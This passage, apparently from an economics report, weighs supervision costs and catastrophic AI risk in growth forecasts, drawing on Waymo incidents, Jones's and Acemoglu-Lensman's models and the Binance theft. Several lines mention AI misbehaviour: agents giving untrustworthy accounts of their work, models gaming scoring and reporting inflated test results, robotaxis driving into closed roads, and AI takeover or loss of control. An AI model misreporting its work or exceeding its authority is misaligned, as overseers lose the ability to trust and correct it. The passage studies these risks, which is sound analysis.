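The cancellation can also be taken as evidence that supervision is cheap. One company's tests found the fault, so customers did not each have to find it themselves. Central testing costs very little per task once millions of people use a model. But if the tests had missed the fault, customers could not have relied on the agent's own account of its work and would have had to read its logs.

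### Driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is the best evidence that a system can work safely without a person watching each step. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's own analysis of about 271 million driverless miles, which found 841 fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That works out to about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026, or one every 1.5 million miles instead of one every 260,000.

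This is strong evidence on reliability, even allowing for Waymo's interest in the result. But driving suits unsupervised work unusually well, because an injury crash is apparent within seconds, which makes *t* in the cost curves tiny. Economists can therefore infer little from this result about tax advice or corporate strategy.

In November 2026 California ordered Waymo off its freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that several cars had entered a closed section of road and that one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no cars collided.

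Entering a closed road is mainly a failure of adherence, since the cars went where they weren't authorised to go. The crash figures don't include it, so a forecaster who used the 82% as a general measure of good behaviour would have missed the problem that stopped the service.

Waymo paused all its US freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars were easy to correct compared with thousands of human drivers, whose habits no regulator could change in a day. But because the cars share software, several could make the same mistake, and a fault in some of them led Waymo to withdraw all of them from freeways. A productivity estimate should subtract the rides lost to the pause.

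### Prescriptions with less and less review

Supervision could also decrease in stages as a system builds a track record. For example, a telemedicine service might let an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician would review every prescription for the first 500 patients, and after that only a weekly sample.

Reviewing only a sample of cases could save physicians a lot of time. If each review takes three minutes, reviewing the first 500 patients takes a physician 25 hours. If the service later treated 1,000 patients a week and the physician reviewed 50 of them, supervision would take two and a half hours a week instead of the 50 hours needed to review every patient.

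If the full reviews found no serious errors in 500 cases, that would show only that the rate of serious errors is below 0.6%, by the same 95% standard as before. A system that made one serious error in every 1,000 cases would have about a 60% chance of getting through all 500 without one. That may be acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes would do little harm, but the same review schedule would be reckless for drugs with a narrow margin between a helpful dose and a dangerous one.

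The service could instead handle adherence by letting the system choose only from a short list of creams. The physician then wouldn't have to check whether it had prescribed something stronger. A restriction like this costs almost nothing per patient, but it limits how much work the AI can take over.

### The supervision figures a forecaster needs

A forecaster could express most of this disagreement in one number, the elasticity of supervision. It measures how fast supervision hours grow as firms delegate more work:

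$$H = k\,L^{\varepsilon}$$

*H* is hours of supervision, *L* is the amount of delegated work, measured in the hours people would have needed to do it, and *k* is a constant. Suppose a firm spends 200 hours supervising 1,000 hours of delegated work, which saves 80% of the hours, and then delegates ten times as much work.

| Elasticity (ε) | What it would mean | Supervision hours | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
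| 0 | a fixed sample is enough | 200 | 98% |
| 0.5 | supervision grows more slowly than the work | about 630 | 94% |
| 1 | people check the same share as before | 2,000 | 80% |
| 1.2 | the added work is harder to check | about 3,170 | 68% |

Catalini and colleagues in effect expect a high elasticity for proper supervision, and expect firms to leave work unchecked instead of paying for it. Measuring supervision hours alone would therefore be misleading, because a firm that stopped checking altogether would show an elasticity below zero, as if supervision had become very cheap.

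To tell the two apart, a forecaster would need firms to plant known errors in agents' work and record how many their supervisors catch. Supervision hours should include time spent on instructions, approvals, false alarms, investigations and repairs, valued at the pay of whoever does the work, because a senior engineer's hour costs more than a trainee's. Firms would also have to record how long each error went unnoticed, and count unauthorised actions separately from wrong results. They would need new figures for each new model, as the two versions of Astra show.

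Some of this data would be easy to collect. A medical service that used AI to prescribe could record its physicians' review time per patient and the errors they find. Waymo could report the hours its staff spend helping cars remotely per thousand miles driven. It could also report how often its cars enter closed roads, alongside its crash rate.

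## Large losses and loss of control in growth estimates

Better records of supervision would help economists count the failures that happen every week, but would help little with failures that have never happened, such as a cyberattack that stops payments for months or AI systems that people can no longer switch off. Some economists think the losses from such failures could outweigh everything else in the calculation. Others usually reply that nobody can estimate these losses well enough to include them in a forecast.

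### Three scenarios without a catastrophe

Korinek and colleagues describe three paths for the US economy up to the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where firms use AI | 35% | 57% | over 120% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
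| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth in the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The scenarios include losses, but only to jobs and pay. In the extreme scenario, office and professional workers earn 11.5% less than they would have without AI. Korinek and colleagues leave out catastrophic risks, though they say these could be important in any of the three scenarios.

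Multiplying the first, second and fourth rows gives the share of the economy's tasks that AI does in place of a worker: 2%, 9% and 27%. The scenario with the most growth also has by far the highest share. If the risk of a catastrophe rises with that share, leaving out the risk overstates the benefits of the extreme scenario the most.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is 1% in the modest scenario and rises in proportion to the work AI does by itself. GDP without AI is 100.

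| Scenario | GDP if nothing goes wrong | Chance of catastrophe | Expected GDP if it destroys half of output | Expected GDP if it destroys everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 101.6 | 1% | 101.1 | 100.6 |
| Substantial | 108.3 | 4.5% | 105.9 | 103.4 |
| Extreme | 132.4 | 13.5% | 123.5 | 114.5 |

In the worst case, the extreme scenario's lead over the substantial one in expected GDP shrinks from 24 points to 11, but the extreme scenario still ranks first. Few people would accept a 13.5% chance of dying for an 11-point gain. Expected GDP produces this odd ranking because it counts a death only as the loss of what that person would have produced.

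None of this makes the published GDP figures wrong. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and say that they aren't predictions. The omission matters when somebody uses the scenarios to decide how fast AI ought to advance. Their survey of 10,980 US adults, whose median answers imply a GDP gain of 8.6%, has the same omission. Its questions covered what AI will be able to do, how widely and productively people will use it, whether it will work alone, and how long displaced workers will take to find jobs, but not what might go wrong.

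### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, one of the economists who wrote the scenarios, had already built a model with the missing risk in it. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. Society should keep using it as long as

$$v(c) \le \frac{g}{\delta}$$

where *g* is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and *v(c)* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. The right side is 10. Using the AI is therefore worthwhile at first, but life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and society should stop when *v* reaches 10.

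How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. Then *v* rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much as today, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%.

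The answer is just as sensitive to the risk. At 2% a year the right side falls to 5, already below 6, so society shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up".

A second version of the model has a single gamble at the start, so Jones does not have to choose a yearly risk. Instead, he calculates the largest chance of extinction that would be worth taking.

| γ | For 10% growth instead of 2% | For infinite consumption at once | For 10% growth and half the death rate |
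|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the middle column, even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1% when γ is 2, because wellbeing from consumption has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, an average American is at 6 today, and no amount of consumption could raise that above 7. Longer lives have no such ceiling, so halving the death rate justifies much larger risks. An economist who thinks AI will mainly produce cheaper reports should therefore tolerate much less risk than one who thinks it will cure cancer.

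On the same scale with γ at 2, the invented risks in the earlier illustration reverse its ranking. If a catastrophe means extinction, expected wellbeing is 6.00 without AI, 5.96 in the modest scenario, 5.80 in the substantial one and 5.40 in the extreme one. These figures leave out medical advances, which could easily change the order again. But a reader with only the GDP figures would not know there was a trade-off to consider.

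Jones also gives a reason to expect risk to rise with the pace of AI. He thinks an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is the kind most likely to threaten human existence. If he is right, a forecaster who projects fast growth also has to account for the risk of catastrophe.

### What reducing the risk would be worth

If AI is coming anyway, society can still pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that US government agencies use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000.

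How much to spend depends on how well spending reduces the risk. Jones assumes that the risk over the next ten years is 1% if nobody does anything about it, that at most half of that risk is avoidable, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The calculation counts only people alive today. Including one future generation of the same size raises the recommended spending to 29.5% of GDP.

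This is a surprisingly large amount for a third of a percentage point, and the inputs are guesses. Jones therefore ran the model 10 million times with different values, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In 33% it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Dividing the baseline risk by ten, or making the spending a fifth as effective, is enough to reduce the best amount to zero.

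Even if governments followed this advice, GDP might barely change, because spending on safety counts as output too. In Jones's model, people would consume less but total income would stay the same. A GDP projection therefore can't show whether an economy consumes its gains from AI or spends most of them on safety.

### Waiting to find out

Another response to an unknown risk is to adopt AI slowly and see what happens. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If a disaster comes, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Roughly, a sector should adopt once

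$$\text{extra output now} > \mu\,\lambda\,\eta \times \text{loss from being stuck}$$

Here μ is the current estimate of the chance that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector can't go back. Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20% and set λ at 5% a year and η at 50%. They chose 20% by doubling the roughly 10% risk of existential catastrophe in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters.

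In this model, η stands for a lack of correctability. If it is zero, the right side becomes zero and every sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it is better, however likely a disaster is. The projections by Goldman Sachs, the OECD and others in effect assume that either μ or η is zero.

Waiting helps because each quiet year is reassuring. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimate of μ falls from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one. If it grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60. Their equation gives these shares of sectors that should have switched:

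| Years from now | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |

In the model, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly. The damage is proportional to what the technology can do, so faster improvement means more harm to a sector that cannot abandon it. Most of its benefits also lie in the distant future, so delaying adoption by a few years gives up little of their value.

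In the OECD's adoption paths, 23% to 60% of firms use AI after ten years, although under this model almost none should. But the model assumes severe damage. A disaster causes each stuck sector to lose one to five times its output for as long as it stays stuck. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, Acemoglu and Lensman find the opposite, that faster growth justifies faster adoption. The 60-year figure also depends heavily on the 4% discount rate, which is barely above the 3.8% growth rate. Each dollar of permanent damage therefore counts about seven times as much as it does with 2.6% growth. The model can't be used for growth above 4%, which rules out the extreme scenario's 15.4%.

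A more basic doubt concerns Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. If people find the faults only by using AI, they will know little more after waiting 20 years than they do now, and a few careful early trials would be better than waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman raise this possibility and say there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the numbers.

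Acemoglu and Lensman's result about firms holds without precise numbers. A firm that bears only part of the damage adopts AI too early. A tax on AI use could correct this, but a single rate for all sectors would only delay adoption everywhere, and a sector where firms lose little and everyone else loses a lot could still go first. To change the order, a government would have to tax sectors differently or keep the most dangerous ones from adopting AI until the risk looks low. Acemoglu and Lensman mostly have harmful uses in mind, as Acemoglu did with his bad tasks, but the same reasoning applies to systems that exceed their instructions.

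### A small chance of a large loss

None of these models is necessary for a first estimate. If there is a yearly probability *q* of permanently losing a share *b* of GDP, then

$$\text{expected growth} \approx \text{projected growth} - q \times b$$

A hypothetical 1% chance each year of a 10% loss would lower expected growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, more than offsetting Acemoglu's TFP gain of about 0.066 points a year.

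The estimate depends heavily on the loss being permanent. If the economy recovers within a year, expected GDP is 0.1% lower in each year, but the loss doesn't build up. After ten years, expected GDP is about 1% lower if losses are permanent and still only 0.1% lower if they are temporary. Economies often recover from disasters, so a forecaster who uses the formula should have a reason to think that the economy wouldn't recover from this one.

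The formula can also be solved for *q*, which avoids having to guess it. The last column below shows how much AI would have to raise the probability of a permanent 10% loss to cancel each projected gain.

| Estimate | Gain, points a year | Yearly chance of a 10% loss that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.066 | 0.7% |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 | 1.5% |
| OECD, US TFP | 0.25 to 0.6 | 2.5% to 6% |
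| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | 15% |

A small risk of a large loss matters most for the lowest growth estimates. If Goldman's figure is right, a 1% yearly risk of losing a tenth of GDP matters little, though the same risk of losing all of it probably does matter. But the possible gain and the possible loss are related. Acemoglu's gain is small because AI does only 4.6% of tasks in his model, and an AI that does so little may not be able to cause a 10% loss.

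### The Binance theft

In October 2026 hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The theft was the biggest of its kind and took minutes, as Condon (2026) reported in *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack*. Futurism reported that the hackers had hijacked an AI tool during months of preparation. The AI was only one part of the attack, and Binance's early inquiries also looked at an engineer's laptop, according to Radcliffe in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*.

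World GDP is about $100 trillion, so the theft amounts to 0.006% of it. That share overstates the effect on GDP, because theft transfers wealth without destroying output. Binance had reserves to cover 90% of the missing assets and promised to repay its customers in full. A record loss can therefore leave GDP unchanged, or even raise it slightly, since the wages of the federal agents tracing the money count towards GDP.

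The theft also shows how hard it is to extrapolate from observed losses to losses large enough to matter for growth. A loss of 10% of world GDP would be about 1,600 times as large. Suppose one loss the size of Binance's happens each year, and losses ten times as large are ten times as rare. The 10% loss would then happen about once in 1,600 years and reduce growth by an average of 0.006 percentage points a year. If losses ten times as large are only three times as rare, it would happen about once in 34 years and reduce growth by an average of 0.3 points a year. The second reduction is nearly 50 times the first, and an economist can't tell from a handful of thefts which to use.

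### Whether to leave the term out

That range is a good reason to keep catastrophe out of a GDP forecast. A finance ministry planning next year's budget needs the most likely path, and a 1% risk doesn't change it. Over three or five years, a forecaster can reasonably state only that the figure assumes no disaster, as forecasters do with wars.

GDP is also a poor measure of large losses and loss of control. Jones notes that about 1.3 million Americans died in the Covid-19 pandemic and the economy lost nearly 4% of GDP. At $10 million each, the deaths represent a loss of about $13 trillion, or nearly half of a year's GDP. GDP also might not show a loss of control over AI, because output could keep rising if AI systems kept the factories running but people no longer decided what the factories made.

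An economist who adds only the extreme losses to a growth estimate is being as selective as one who adds only the extreme gains. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Wynne and Derr, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 2025) includes a chart of possible paths for US GDP per person to 2050. One path continues the past trend of about 1.9% a year, and another adds 0.3 points a year for a decade. In a third, GDP per person shoots upwards as machines learn to produce everything, and in a fourth it falls to zero because humans are extinct. A 3% chance of extinction would cancel the whole gain from the extra 0.3 points, but any chance of the third path would make expected GDP enormous regardless.

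In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, Richey objects that neither extreme line comes from a model, a regression or even a spreadsheet. That's true, and Wynne and Derr call the lines hypothetical. But the chart is more informative than most projections in one respect, because it shows readers that somebody considered the possibility of extinction.

A growth estimate that adds up only the gains gives the same answer as one that sets the probability of catastrophe to zero, and hardly anyone who has studied the question believes it is zero. AI Frontiers traces the gap between low and high forecasts to disagreements over which jobs AI can do, how much institutions will slow it down, and whether it can automate innovation. All three concern the size of the gain. Forecasters' downside scenarios, such as the disappointing one from Oxford Economics, are mostly about gains that fail to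 arrive.

Growth estimates already include other numbers that lack data, such as Acemoglu's guess about hard tasks and Goldman's illustrative cut-offs. Economists have also studied rare disasters for decades, mainly to explain share and bond prices. When they can't measure a probability well, they usually show results for several values.

Reporting a forecast with its break-even risk seems better here too than subtracting a guessed loss from catastrophe. Subtracting the guess would produce a forecast worse than what exists now, because readers couldn't separate the evidence from the guess. Reporting the break-even risk would be easy and wouldn't commit the forecaster to a view on how dangerous AI is.

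### How far apart the probabilities are

Readers would then have to supply a probability, and informed people disagree widely about it. According to Forbes Australia, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He is concerned that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the scoring. The inflated results that two models reported in Epoch AI's tests are a small example of that behaviour, though far from a takeover.

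Wynne and Derr wrote that there was little empirical evidence for giving much weight to either extreme scenario. They considered an extra 0.3 points a year for a decade more reasonable. AI has advanced a great deal since their article appeared in 2025, but more capable AI isn't in itself evidence that people will lose control of it. Christiano's warning is a judgement, not the result of a model that others could check.

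Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that falls between these views. The median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. People who publish on AI may take its power more seriously than others do, and they have no track record of predicting human extinction.

The next table illustrates what three such views imply for growth, assuming a catastrophe would wipe out all GDP. Christiano gave no number, so 20% is only one possible reading of "high".

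| View | Risk per year | Expected cost, points of growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% over ten years (Jones's baseline) | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 5% over thirty years (the survey's lower median, with an assumed period) | 0.17% | 0.17 |
| 20% over three years (one reading of "high risk") | 7.2% | 7.2 |

The first two are larger than Acemoglu's yearly gain and smaller than the OECD's. The third is larger than every projection in the report's opening table except the extreme scenario, in which growth in the final year is 13.4 points above normal. On Jones's measure of wellbeing, with γ at 2 and no medical advances, even that much extra growth wouldn't justify a 20% risk.
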